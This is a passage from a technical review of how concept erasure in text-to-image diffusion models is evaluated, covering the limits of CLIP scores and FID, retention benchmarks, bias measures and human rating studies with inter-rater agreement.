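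CLIP accuracy is the share of images whose vectors are closer to the target phrase than to an alternative phrase, so it should be low after a successful erasure. Q16 uses the same rule, but with learned vectors instead of written phrases. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari et al., 2023), which introduced Concept Ablation, used the anchor as the alternative, for example "cat" for Grumpy Cat.

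### Low for the target, high for everything else

Testers look for a low CLIP score between the erased model's images and the target phrase as evidence of removal, and a high score between its images from ordinary prompts and those prompts as evidence of retention. Kumari and colleagues did both, using other cat breeds to check retention after erasing Grumpy Cat. Li and colleagues used 200 COCO captions to check general retention, while *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) used 10,000.

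In some papers, a high score on prompts that request the target also counts as success. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) reports this score to check that the erased model still draws the harmless parts of such prompts. The check works only if the text used for scoring leaves out the target's name. Otherwise, a target that survives the erasure raises the score.

The main difficulty in using CLIP similarity to measure removal is that no fixed score means the concept is absent. In *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), who developed the ErasePro method, erased "naked" with "clothed" as the anchor and tested the models on prompts for nude images.

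| Model | CLIP score for the target | CLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.815 | 100% |
| UCE | 0.789 | 99% |
| Concept Ablation | 0.738 | 64% |
| ErasePro | 0.721 | 0% |

ErasePro's CLIP score is only 12% below the base model's, although the forced choice assigned none of ErasePro's images to the target. Calculating relative erasure from CLIP scores would therefore be meaningless. The scores of Concept Ablation and ErasePro differ by 0.017, less than those of UCE and the base model, yet their CLIP accuracies differ by 64 percentage points.

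An experiment by George and colleagues also shows that harmless images have some similarity to the target. Their method penalises images during training only when their CLIP similarity to the target exceeds a threshold. When they removed the threshold while erasing Pikachu, the model stopped drawing Pikachu, but recognition of related concepts fell from 76% to 8% and of unrelated ones from 88% to 49%. They recommend a threshold that 5% to 10% of harmless images still exceed, so even a carefully chosen threshold produces false alarms.

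Damage to other concepts also looks small because unrelated images still score well above zero. In a hypothetical example, the base model averages 0.32 on ordinary captions, and unrelated images average 0.12. If the erased model produced unrelated images for 5% of its prompts, its average would fall only to 0.31. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) divides the erased model's score by the base model's, which removes differences of scale between papers. But the ratio here would still be 0.97, which looks like almost perfect retention.

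### A test against known labels

Liu and colleagues' audit of NudeNet, Q16 and the style classifier also covered CLIP. They generated images from prompts with and without the target, then scored each image against both versions of the prompt. For nudity and Van Gogh's style, the four sets of scores overlapped heavily, so no cut-off could reliably separate images with the target from images without it. One likely reason is that the two prompts share most of their words. If both describe a man walking through wheat fields, for example, most of the score depends on the man and the wheat.

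Averaging over many images reduces noise, so a difference between average scores can be real even when individual scores overlap. But that difference can't show whether a few images lost the target completely or all of them changed slightly.

Liu and colleagues then tested how accurately CLIP classifies images as containing the target or not, using equal numbers of each. The real images came from the datasets used to train the usual detectors. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly; guessing would give 50%.

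| Target phrase | Alternative phrase | Real images | LAION | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "church" | "bird" | 100% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| "parachute" | "bird" | 100% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| "nude" | "properly dressed" | 66.1% | 82.1% | 77.9% |
| "with Van Gogh style" | "without Van Gogh style" | 66.4% | 70.2% | 87.0% |

For the two objects, CLIP did much better than ResNet-50, probably because it had to choose between only two phrases instead of 1,000 classes.

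CLIP made different errors on generated images for nudity and for Van Gogh's style. It found 99.4% of the nude images, but its precision of 69.5% implies that it also labeled about 44% of the harmless images as nude. An erasure that removed all nudity and left ordinary pictures of people could therefore appear to reduce nudity by only 56%. For Van Gogh's style, CLIP raised few false alarms but missed 21% of the images in that style, so it would tend to overstate erasure rates.

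### Why the alternative phrase matters

The phrases for Van Gogh's style differ only in "with" and "without", and CLIP handles negation poorly. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that CLIP got questions about absent objects right in almost exactly the cases where it got the same questions about present objects wrong, as if the negation were not there. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), the best result on a four-way test of negation was 39%, against 25% for guessing. If CLIP had ignored "without" completely, Liu and colleagues' two phrases would have been almost interchangeable. The 87% on generated images shows that the wording had some effect, but the 66% on paintings may be due more to a poor choice of phrases than to CLIP being unable to recognise Van Gogh.

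Chen, Wang and colleagues used "artist" as the alternative concept for four painters. On the base model's images, CLIP accuracy was 100% for Monet, Dalí and Greg Rutkowski but only 23% for Van Gogh, so a method that did nothing would seem to erase Van Gogh from 77% of images. The base model's Van Gogh images had almost the same similarity scores for "Van Gogh" (0.746) and "artist" (0.747), while its Monet images scored 0.819 for "Monet" and 0.756 for "artist". Every erased model with a reported figure had 0% accuracy for Van Gogh, which looks like complete success to readers who don't also see the base model's 23%.

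A distant alternative can cause the opposite problem, making a successful erasure count as a failure. If a model that has erased "church" draws a castle instead, the picture is probably still closer to "church" than to "bird". Liu and colleagues' near-perfect result doesn't show how well CLIP would separate churches from other old stone buildings. The choice also has no "neither" option, so CLIP assigns even a shapeless or ruined image to one of the two phrases.

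Using the anchor as the alternative favours methods trained to produce that anchor. It also excludes methods that have no anchor, which is why Chen, Wang and colleagues report no CLIP accuracy for ESD. A fairer comparison would use the same alternatives for every method, chosen from what a model might plausibly draw after a good erasure, and report the base model's result for each alternative.

### Word order, counts and background

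CLIP often matches an image to a text as if both were unordered collections of things. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes how CLIP can pair attributes with objects almost arbitrarily. Winoground tests for this weakness with pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, each with its own image. According to *GenAI-Bench* (2024), the CLIP score matched both captions and images correctly in 7.8% of cases. Random scores would succeed in one case in six, and a score based on asking a model whether the image shows the text reached 46.0%.

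Word order hardly matters for a one-word target such as "church", but it matters more when measuring retention. If, after erasure, a model responds to "a white dog on a red sofa" with a red dog on a white sofa, the CLIP score may barely change.

CLIP is similarly weak at counting. *CountVideoBench* (2026) summarises evidence that CLIP fails to match images to "a photo of N objects" even for small numbers, because its training barely rewards counting. An image model that draws five dogs instead of three may therefore lose little on a retention test. On a removal test, the score is also unlikely to show whether a group still contains one nude figure or three.

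The background of an image can also affect its CLIP score. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that CLIP tended to label pictures with railway tracks "locomotive" or "bullet train" even when the main object was something else. A good erasure of "train" might leave the tracks in place, and CLIP could then still label the picture as a train. A method that removed the tracks too would score better, even though it erased more than the train.

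*From What to How* (2025) found more than 220 failures of this and related kinds. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", and others from writing inside the image. Such writing could affect tests on brands, because a shop sign with the brand's name might score highly even without the logo. CLIP was more robust to misleading backgrounds than ordinary classifiers, but much worse with ambiguous words and with writing in the image. Larger versions of CLIP did better overall.

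### When the generator and the test share an encoder

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP. If testers calculate the CLIP score with the same version, the generator and the test can share mistakes. For example, if the encoder represents "crane" mainly as a machine, the generator would draw a machine for someone who wanted a bird, and the score could still be high. Similarly, if the encoder's vector for Van Gogh mostly captures swirling skies, the erasure could leave the style of his quieter portraits intact, and the test could fail to detect it.

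For this reason, Fuchi and Takagi avoid that text encoder in EraseEval, their evaluation suite. To check whether the target is present, EraseEval uses a detector and a language model that writes captions. To check whether the rest of the picture is preserved, it compares captions of the base and erased models' images using ModernBERT, a text model unrelated to CLIP. For prompts that imply the target, it compares the images directly using EVA02 CLIP, a separately trained model. The retention test also uses EVA02 CLIP, along with the image encoder of a higher-resolution version of ViT-L/14, which is less independent of Stable Diffusion's encoder than EVA02 CLIP is.

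Using a different encoder removes errors specific to one model, but not errors that come from this kind of training. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* reports that two newer models, SigLIP and AIMV2, did no better on negation than CLIP. EVA02 CLIP may well have some of the same weaknesses.

A CLIP score is more likely to mislead when the erasure method also uses CLIP during training. *GLIDE* (2021), a paper on an early text-to-image model, compared classifier-free guidance with CLIP guidance, which steers each image towards a higher CLIP similarity to the prompt. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score more, but people thought classifier-free guidance produced better images that matched the prompts more closely. The paper suggests that CLIP guidance was producing images that the CLIP model used for scoring wrongly rated as close matches. Similarly, an erasure method trained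 to lower CLIP's similarity to the target could lower the score without removing the target from the images.

George and colleagues use ViT-L/14 for both training and CLIP scores, and argue that this keeps the two in the same space. They avoid the worst of the problem by using a vision-language judge to decide whether the target is present. Their CLIP scores measure only how well the images match the rest of the prompt.

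### When a CLIP score is enough

George and colleagues defend continuing to use CLIP scores because nearly all earlier erasure papers report them, which makes comparison easier. CLIP also needs no labelled training images and can cover targets that have no classifier, such as R2D2. The scores are worth reporting for these reasons, but they aren't accurate for every target. They can be compared with scores in older papers only if the CLIP version, scale and prompts are the same.

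CLIP accuracy is probably good enough to check the removal of a distinctive object, such as a parachute, if CLIP passes two checks. First, it must distinguish the base model's images that contain the target from those that don't, using the same phrases as the final test. Second, it must agree with human labels on a sample of the erased model's images. The second check matters because Liu and colleagues tested CLIP only on real images and the base model's images, and Wei and colleagues found that the objects CLIP detected matched annotators' lists much less closely after erasure. For nudity and artistic style, a detector or judge validated on that target gives better evidence.

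In tests of retention, a large fall in the CLIP score on ordinary prompts is a reliable sign that a model has stopped following them, and the score takes little compute. A small fall or none is weaker evidence that the model still follows them, because the score can miss swapped colours, wrong numbers of objects and a few completely ignored prompts.

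## Measuring what the model keeps

Retention measures are meant to detect both collapsed models and smaller damage in models that still work. Collapsed models pass removal tests because they no longer produce anything recognisable.

### When a broken model gets a perfect score

Li and colleagues erased six concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, with their own method and 15 others. Only SAeUron, which suppresses internal features linked to the target, had an average erasure rate of 100%. But its average CLIP score on 200 COCO captions was 14.07, compared with 25.75 for the base model. After SAeUron erased Van Gogh's style, a vision-language model found no apples, cups, sofas, bicycles or dogs in any of the images that should have shown them.

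The collapse affected all six targets, so it may come from how Li and colleagues ran SAeUron, which competes with their own method. The model would still have ranked first in a table that reported only erasure rates.

The same method can also work on one generator and severely damage another. ConceptPrune, which deletes selected weights, had an erasure rate of 88.2% and a CLIP score of 25.56 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On Stable Diffusion 3, its erasure rate was higher, at 97.8%, but its CLIP score was only 15.16.

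An average over targets can hide a collapse on one of them. RECE's average CLIP score of 24.34 looks like mild damage, but it scored between 25.3 and 26.0 for five targets and 17.59 for the sixth, tench (a fish). Most of the drop for Li and colleagues' own method also comes from one target, parachutes, where it scored 19.58.

FID can also reveal a collapse in image quality. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 COCO captions to compare models from which nudity had been erased. The base model's FID was 37.35, compared with 172.88 after fine-tuning with Scissorhands and 307.70 after fine-tuning with EraseDiff.

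In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model with a reward that penalised only CLIP similarity to unsafe prompts. The average nudity score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID rose from 90.9 to 167.5. A different reward, which steered unsafe prompts towards safe descriptions and used 7,000 harmless prompts, cut the nudity score to 0.002 with an FID of 98.5. Removing nudity therefore did not require the larger rise in FID.

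A simple safeguard is to count an image as a success only if it omits the target and shows the rest of what the prompt describes. Blank or ruined images would then count as failures.

### How FID is calculated

FID compares two sets of images, usually a model's outputs and real photographs. A network called Inception, trained to classify ImageNet photographs, turns each image into 2,048 numbers, or features. FID then compares the mean and covariance of these features in the two sets:

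$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The vectors *μ* are the average features of the real (*r*) and generated (*g*) images, so the first term measures how far apart these averages are. The covariance matrices Σ describe how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second term is zero when the two covariance matrices are equal.

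With only one feature, the formula becomes simpler:

$$\text{FID} = (\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

Here σ is the standard deviation. A model that always generates nearly the same image has too small a σ, so its FID rises even if that image is good.

The FID formula doesn't include the prompts, so a model's FID could stay the same even if it generated a church for every bus prompt and a bus for every church prompt.

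### Why FID scores are hard to compare

FID tends to be higher when it is computed from fewer images, so a score from 1,000 images isn't comparable with one from 30,000. Even two samples from the same model have slightly different averages, which adds an expected Tr(Σᵣ)/*n*ᵣ + Tr(Σ_g)/*n*_g to the first term, where each *n* is the number of images in a set. Sampling error usually adds more to the second term, because each covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate.

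The score also depends on the prompts and the reference photographs. Wei and colleagues compared all their generated images with the same 40,504 COCO photographs. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 42.85 on their object prompts and 130.03 on their celebrity prompts. Even good portraits look unlike COCO's everyday scenes, so the higher score doesn't mean that the model draws celebrities badly.

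The third problem is that Inception learned features for sorting photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, very few of which are kinds of people. A warped face or hand may therefore hardly change the features, although a person would notice it at once.

Some alternatives fix part of this. Kernel Inception Distance uses the same features, but its estimator doesn't have the sample-size bias. CMMD uses a similar distance with CLIP features instead of Inception features. Neither solves the reference set problem. For erasure, a sensible reference is the set of images the base model generates from the same prompts, since the goal is to measure what the erasure changed.

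Kumar and colleagues argue that FID measures a shift in the distribution of images, not a loss of visible quality. They suggest that some rival methods get good scores by producing smoother or less varied pictures, but they support this only with example pictures. They also had a reason to criticise the measure, because their own model had an FID of 52.28, worse than most of its rivals. But their point about FID is correct, because it rises for any difference from the reference set, whether or not people would consider that difference a flaw.

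### LPIPS and learned preference scores

LPIPS, the perceptual distance used in tests of style erasure, can also measure retention if the prompts are harmless. A small distance between the base and erased models' images is then good evidence that little has changed, but a large one may only reflect a different layout.

Learned preference scores come from models trained on people's judgments of generated images. One of them, HPSv2, is based on CLIP and predicts which images people would prefer. Kumar and colleagues used HPSv2 both to calculate the reward during training and to track image quality, so an increase in its score is weak evidence that the images improved.

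*Erasing More Than Intended?*, the paper that introduced the EraseBench benchmark, uses a model called RAHF instead. RAHF scores an image separately for attractiveness and for freedom from visible flaws, and it marks where the flaws are. After UCE erased "cat", scores on related concepts fell from 87.7 to 72.4 for freedom from flaws and from 80.9 to 73.8 for attractiveness.

The two scores can also change by different amounts. When AdvUnlearn, a method that trains against adversarial prompts, erased "lock", the flaw score fell from 85.2 to 66.2 while attractiveness stayed at about 77. *Erasing More Than Intended?* doesn't use RAHF for artistic styles, because RAHF's developers did not train it to judge them.

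### Better FID, worse retention

A more direct test is to prompt the model for other concepts by name and count how often they appear in the images. Wei and colleagues did this with concepts picked at random from the target concept's domain and with the five that ChatGPT identified as most similar to the target. Their results show that FID can be very misleading.

| Model | FID, objects | Random objects kept | Similar objects kept | FID, styles | Random styles kept | Similar styles kept |
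|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.85 | 94.4% | 94.5% | 111.10 | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| Concept Ablation | 45.04 | 94.4% | 94.2% | 93.95 | 39.5% | 27.7% |
| ESD | 34.81 | 87.8% | 74.6% | 86.44 | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| UCE | 34.64 | 93.4% | 86.0% | 99.18 | 39.7% | 30.2% |
| MACE | 43.90 | 91.6% | 79.4% | 91.85 | 62.4% | 58.1% |

After ESD erased objects, FID improved by 8 points while the share of similar objects that still appeared fell by 20 points. Concept Ablation had the worst FID but did almost no damage to other objects, mainly because it hardly erased anything. For styles, ESD had both the best FID and the worst retention.

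Wei and colleagues interpret the FID results as showing that most methods preserve image quality. When a style is erased, however, FID may improve because the model has lost an ability. If it can no longer imitate a painter and produces something closer to a photograph, its images become more like COCO's. The cause is less clear for objects, but FID doesn't measure whether a prompt for a dog produced a dog.

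The table also shows that random concepts can be a harder test in one domain than in another. The random styles are other painters, and UCE lost about 40% of the base model's success on them. The random objects are things such as a bicycle when the target is a cat, and UCE lost only about 1% on them.

### Similar, paired and related concepts

EraseBench tests several kinds of neighbour. Some look like the target, such as a tiger when the target is "cat", and some are similar artists, such as Cézanne when the target is Van Gogh. Others often occur together with the target, as with lock and key, or belong to the same category, as with goldfish and guppy. Each concept has more than ten prompts, with ten images per prompt. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the neighbour in the images.

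| Model | Visually similar objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| Receler | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |

For members of the same category as the erased concept, the base model scored 92.1%, MACE 66.9%, AdvUnlearn 60.1% and Receler 36.7%. The damage to paired concepts is more surprising, because pairs such as a lock and a key don't look alike. Erasure can evidently spread between things that only tend to appear together.

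UCE preserved neighbours best, but it also erased the least. In the test with visually similar objects, CLIP still recognised the target in 41.8% of UCE's images, compared with 8.1% of Receler's. EraseBench used an empty text as the anchor for every method that needs one. An empty anchor often erases poorly, so UCE might erase more and do more damage with a different one.

Developers can try to protect neighbours by adding them to the list of concepts to preserve. EraseBench tested this while erasing "cat", adding concepts such as tiger and panther one at a time. Images of the neighbours improved but still had flaws, and cats gradually reappeared as the list grew. The paper shows this trade-off only through example images, so its size is unclear.

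### Losing the chair with the couch

Saha and colleagues' benchmark, SEE, measures how often the concepts that should remain still appear. They combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, and generated four images per prompt with each model. When they checked the images with CLIP, the rate fell from 92.2% for the base model to 66.9% for UCE, 57.6% for RECE and between 53% and 56% for MACE, AdvUnlearn, ESD and SPM. Three vision-language models gave similar figures, so the choice of CLIP probably doesn't explain the drop.

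Saha and colleagues found that models retained concepts less well the closer they were to the erased one. This held whether closeness was measured by the similarity of CLIP's text vectors or by how many words differ between two descriptions. In one example, erasing "blue couch" with any of the methods shown left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

These losses are much larger than those in Wei and colleagues' tests, where UCE produced 93.4% of random objects and 86.0% of similar ones. Both benchmarks use the same 79 objects, and their base models scored about the same. The prompts probably explain much of the gap. Wei and colleagues asked for "an image of" a single object, while most SEE prompts add up to three attributes. SEE also erases narrow targets such as "red car", so the model has to preserve very close neighbours such as "red bus".

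### Attributes on the wrong object

After an object is erased from a model, attributes the prompt gives that object can appear on other objects instead. Saha and colleagues prompted models for an erased object with an attribute and a second object without one, such as a blue couch and a potted plant. The models often drew a blue plant, when ideally the couch would disappear and the plant would look normal.

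CLIP detected the attribute on the second object in 35.0% of the base model's images. After erasure, the share rose to between 52.1% (UCE) and 61.1% (SPM), and the three vision-language models again gave similar results.

The base model's figure is high, so many of these errors existed before erasure. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the erased models, because the base model can put the colour on the couch, while an erased model has only one object left to colour. But the user still gets a blue plant they didn't ask for, and a test that only checks for a plant would count the image as correct.

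Erasing a concept can make a model worse at generating combinations of objects, even when the concept is unrelated to them. Kumar and colleagues used GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about number, colour, position and combinations of objects, to test a model from which RECE had erased nudity. Success with single objects fell only from 97.8% to 94.7%, but success with two objects fell from 39.7% to 27.0%.

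### Why COCO captions miss the damage

The usual retention test measures FID and CLIP score on COCO captions. Few of these captions describe anything similar to a particular erased concept, so damage to similar concepts hardly affects an average over thousands of captions.

Li and colleagues' results for erasing Van Gogh's style show how much this test can miss. The researchers measured the CLIP score on COCO captions and also prompted the models for five other artists and five unrelated objects.

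| Model | CLIP score, COCO captions | Other artists' styles missing | Unrelated objects missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 25.75 | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| UCE | 26.22 | 12.8% | 1.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 25.75 | 27.2% | 0.7% |
| ESD | 25.20 | 37.0% | 0.7% |
| ConceptPrune | 26.01 | 39.2% | 0.9% |
| SAeUron | 12.83 | 54.6% | 100% |

AdvUnlearn had the same COCO score as the base model, although its images were missing other artists' styles more than four times as often. ConceptPrune's COCO score improved, although it lost those styles in 39.2% of images. Only SAeUron, which had stopped drawing almost everything, had a clearly worse COCO score.

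AdvUnlearn also has an advantage on this test. By default, it trains with COCO prompts as examples of what to preserve, so a test on COCO captions mostly measures whether the model kept its performance on prompts like those used in training.

Even the figures for other artists probably understate the damage, because a ruined image can still pass the top-ten rule that Li and colleagues use for styles. By that rule, SAeUron kept other artists' styles in 45.4% of images, although its average CLIP score for those images was only 14.02. A stricter rule or human review would measure what remains more accurately.

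COCO captions are still useful for detecting collapse. To find narrower damage, testers need prompts for concepts closely related to the target, and those concepts should not be on the list the method used in training.

### Gender and ethnicity after erasure

Erasure might also change who appears when a prompt doesn't specify gender or ethnicity. Wei and colleagues tested this with sets of prompts that differ in one word, such as "a person", "a man" and "a woman" walking down a street with an umbrella. Their bias score is

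$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\text{sim}(\text{neutral}_i,\text{reference}_i)-\text{sim}(\text{neutral}_i,\text{other}_i)\Big]$$

where sim is the similarity between two images. The reference group is men for gender and White people for ethnicity. A positive score means that the neutral images look more like those of the reference group. The gender test used 15 sets of prompts and the ethnicity test used 10, with ten images per prompt.

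The table gives the scores based on CLIP similarity. For the erased models, it shows the lowest and highest of five averages, one for each kind of target (objects, celebrities, styles, unsafe content and logos). FMN starts from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the other methods from version 1.4.

| Model | Men over women | White over Black | White over Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1.4 | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
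| Concept Ablation | 0.000 to 0.012 | 0.032 to 0.039 | 0.022 to 0.028 |
| ESD | 0.007 to 0.014 | 0.024 to 0.028 | 0.015 to 0.021 |
| UCE | 0.002 to 0.009 | 0.029 to 0.039 | 0.018 to 0.035 |
| MACE | 0.004 to 0.010 | 0.026 to 0.037 | 0.020 to 0.028 |
| Base 2.1 | 0.009 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
| FMN | −0.002 to 0.002 | 0.027 to 0.035 | 0.037 to 0.042 |

Concept Ablation slightly increased both ethnicity scores for every kind of target, while UCE and MACE sometimes raised and sometimes lowered them. ESD's ethnicity scores were never above the base model's, although Wei and colleagues write that ESD consistently amplified both gender and ethnic bias. Their figures support this claim only for gender.

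Even the gender result depends on the similarity measure. With SSIM, which compares the structure of two images instead of their meaning, ESD's gender score was slightly below the base model's for four of the five kinds of target. The changes are also small, and Wei and colleagues give no margins of error, so some may be noise.

FMN's scores were lower than its base model's in every case. Wei and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had more bias to remove. But damage to the model could also lower the scores, because a model that no longer responded to the words "man" and "woman" would produce equally similar images for both and score close to zero. FMN lost some of its ability to follow prompts, with success on random objects falling from 92.9% to 75.0%. A count of how many neutral prompts produce women, or people of each ethnicity, would be easier to interpret, though annotators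 or a classifier would have to judge gender and ethnicity from appearance.

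## Human judgments

Detectors, classifiers and CLIP scores are substitutes for human judgments of the images. Asking people avoids a detector's errors, but the result then depends on the question, who answers it and how much the raters agree.

### What people are asked

The simplest human judgment is whether the target concept appears in the image. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), three raters judged this for 80 images from a test in which UCE had erased "cat". They also judged whether the prompt's other contents were present and whether they were arranged as described. Two of the three raters had to agree on each point. The table shows how many of the 20 images in each row passed.

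| Images | Cat recognisable | Other contents and setting | Arrangement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| After erasure | 1 | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| Random control | 2 | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| After an intervention to recover the cat | 12 | 17 | 16 | 10 |

The extra questions show that UCE removed the cat and left the rest of the scene almost untouched, which a yes-or-no question about cats would not have revealed. But with only 20 images per row, the 95% interval for the erased model's rate of 1 in 20 is 0.1% to 25%. The recovery of the cat is much clearer, because the gap between 12 and 2 is too large to be chance.

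In a preference study, people choose the best of several images. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* compares its method, PAIR, with ESD, RECE and AGE on 50 cases of nudity removal. Fifty participants saw the original image next to the four methods' versions, unlabelled and in random order. They chose PAIR's version 49.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

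This is good evidence that people preferred PAIR to the other three methods, but it doesn't measure how often erasure succeeds. The best of the four images may still show nudity, and if all four remove it, the choice depends on something else, such as the background.

Raters can also give scores. Wang and colleagues had ten people compare erased images with the base model's and score them from 1 to 5 for removal of the target, preservation of everything else and naturalness. They added up the scores over 20 groups of images, so totals could range from 200 to 1,000. One variant of ESD got 612 for removal, an average of 3.1 and close to the middle of the scale, and another got 701. The totals combine nudity, characters, styles and violence, so a method could do well on one and badly on another without the total showing it.

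To test whether an artist's style has been erased, raters can score how closely the model's images resemble the artist's work. An average of 3 out of 5 is hard to interpret alone, so raters should also score some of the artist's real works and some pictures by similar painters, without knowing which are which. If the model's images score no higher than the similar painters' pictures, little that is specific to the artist remains.

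### Wording and the order of criteria

People find it harder to judge that something is absent than that it is present. For *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompts with negation, 36 annotators checked statements about 600 images, with three annotators per image. All three agreed on 88.3% of affirmative statements but only 70.2% of negated ones. The two groups of statements may differ in other ways, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, asking annotators "Is there a cat?" is probably safer than asking "Is the image free of cats?"

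Definitions matter at least as much. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* sorts images into four classes: full violation, partial violation, safe and not relevant. The last class catches nudity tests in which no person appears, so a collapsed model gets no credit for them. But the rubric for nudity lists "topless but wearing bottoms" under partial violations and fully exposed breasts under full ones. A topless woman in jeans fits both. The choice affects the score, because the paper's safety rate counts partial violations as successes. (The human raters saw a shortened version of the rubric.)

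When raters judge images by several criteria, the order of the criteria can decide which method wins. The PAIR study put removal of nudity first, then consistency with the original scene, then naturalness. An image that removes all the nudity but changes the room should beat one that keeps the room and leaves a little nudity. In the paper's automatic measurements, SPM, which wasn't among the four candidates, preserved the original layout best, with a similarity of 80.7 against 75.1 for PAIR, but a detector found nudity in 25% of its images, against 2.7% for PAIR. Raters told to put consistency first might well have preferred SPM had it been included. The study used only one order, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing it.

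### The largest set of labels

Chen and colleagues labelled 8,015 images that the base model generated from their four prompt sets, the largest labelled set in the studies discussed here. Three experts judged each image for nudity, violence and horror, and the majority decided. They found nudity in 16.0% of the images, violence in 11.0% and horror in 21.5%. Overall, 42.3% of the images had at least one label, and some had more than one.

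Chen and colleagues then used human labels to choose a detector. They compared four:

- NudeNet, which covers only nudity.
- CLIP, which had to choose one of four descriptions, one for each theme and a neutral one.
- MHSC, a multi-head classifier trained on top of CLIP's image encoder, which gives a separate verdict on each theme.
- A visual question-answering model, which they asked whether the image showed any of a list of things. A probability of "yes" above 0.5 counted as a detection.

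The table shows the results for horror. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's accuracy, recall and F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall).

| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering model | 89.3% | 94.8% | 75% | 13% |
| CLIP | 74.6% | 48.2% | 58% | 15% |
| MHSC | 73.6% | 16.0% | 72% | 3% |

The accuracy figures show little of the difference between the detectors. All three rows imply that about 29% of the images showed horror, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been 71% accurate. MHSC was only slightly more accurate and missed five in six horror images. For violence, CLIP was 90.7% accurate but found only 35.0% of the violent images. NudeNet was 81.8% accurate on nudity, which is also unimpressive if nudity was about as rare as in the full set, where flagging nothing would be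 84% accurate. The 29% for horror is well above the full set's 21.5%, though, so the comparison may have used only some of the images.

CLIP's recall was low partly because Chen and colleagues limited it to one label per image, while the experts could give several. CLIP therefore missed at least one label for any image that showed both violence and horror.

Chen and colleagues give three reasons why people and models disagreed. The first is tolerance, as MHSC flagged images less readily than the question-answering model did. The second is differing interpretations of abstract or artistic content, and the third is variation in image quality. The themes also overlap. Their scheme counts blood as violence, but blood in a scene without a fight can look more like horror.

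The question-answering model was a sensible choice for grading the erasure methods because it has high recall. By its measure, SLD at maximum strength reduced horror on I2P by 90%. If its 13% false-positive rate had held for SLD's images, the measured reduction could not have exceeded about 56%, even with every trace of horror gone. The question-answering model must therefore have produced far fewer false positives on SLD's images than on the base model's. One likely explanation is that most false positives came from gloomy pictures that were nearly horror, and SLD removed those as well.

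The experts' labels cover only the base model's images, so they can't show how accurate the detector is after erasure. Komaei Koma and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, labelled images from erased models.

### How far raters agree

Raw agreement is misleading when a concept is rare. Researchers therefore usually report a kappa statistic, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{chance}}}{1 - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

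Each *P* is the probability that two raters give the same answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two raters each find nudity in 20 of an erased model's 1,000 images, but only 10 of those images are the same. They agree on 98% of the images, but they would agree on 96.1% by chance, so kappa is only 0.49. Kappa better reflects that each rater rejected half of the images in which the other found nudity.

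Agreement between judges, measured by kappa, was 0.72 in *NegT2IBench*, where most judgments were about whether something was in the picture. It was 0.46 in the PAIR study, which means two participants would choose the same image roughly 65% of the time if the other images split the remaining votes fairly evenly. The PAIR researchers had removed ambiguous cases after a pilot with experts, so agreement on unselected images would probably be lower. Rastogi and colleagues found a kappa of 0.24 for deliberately contentious images.

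Most of the other studies here don't report how often raters agreed. Chen and colleagues describe a majority vote without saying how often it was 2 to 1. Wang and colleagues report only total scores, and *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* reports only majority decisions. Readers can't tell whether the labels reflect a consensus or a narrow vote.

### Who should judge

Who is best placed to judge an erasure depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. If an artist is worried about losing sales to imitations, the relevant judges are potential buyers, most of whom are not experts. An image that lay viewers mistake for the artist's work can compete with that work even if a specialist sees at once that the brushwork is wrong.

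An artist whose style has been erased can judge better than casual viewers whether the model still uses a subtle but distinctive feature of their work, such as a habit of composition. Fans may notice it too, and are easier to recruit in large numbers. But artists have a stake in the result, and may see their own influence in pictures that other people would attribute to a whole movement. Comparing their answers about images generated after erasure with their answers about unlabelled pictures by other painters would show how often that happens.

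Lay viewers are enough for cats and churches, but not for private individuals, whom they have never seen.

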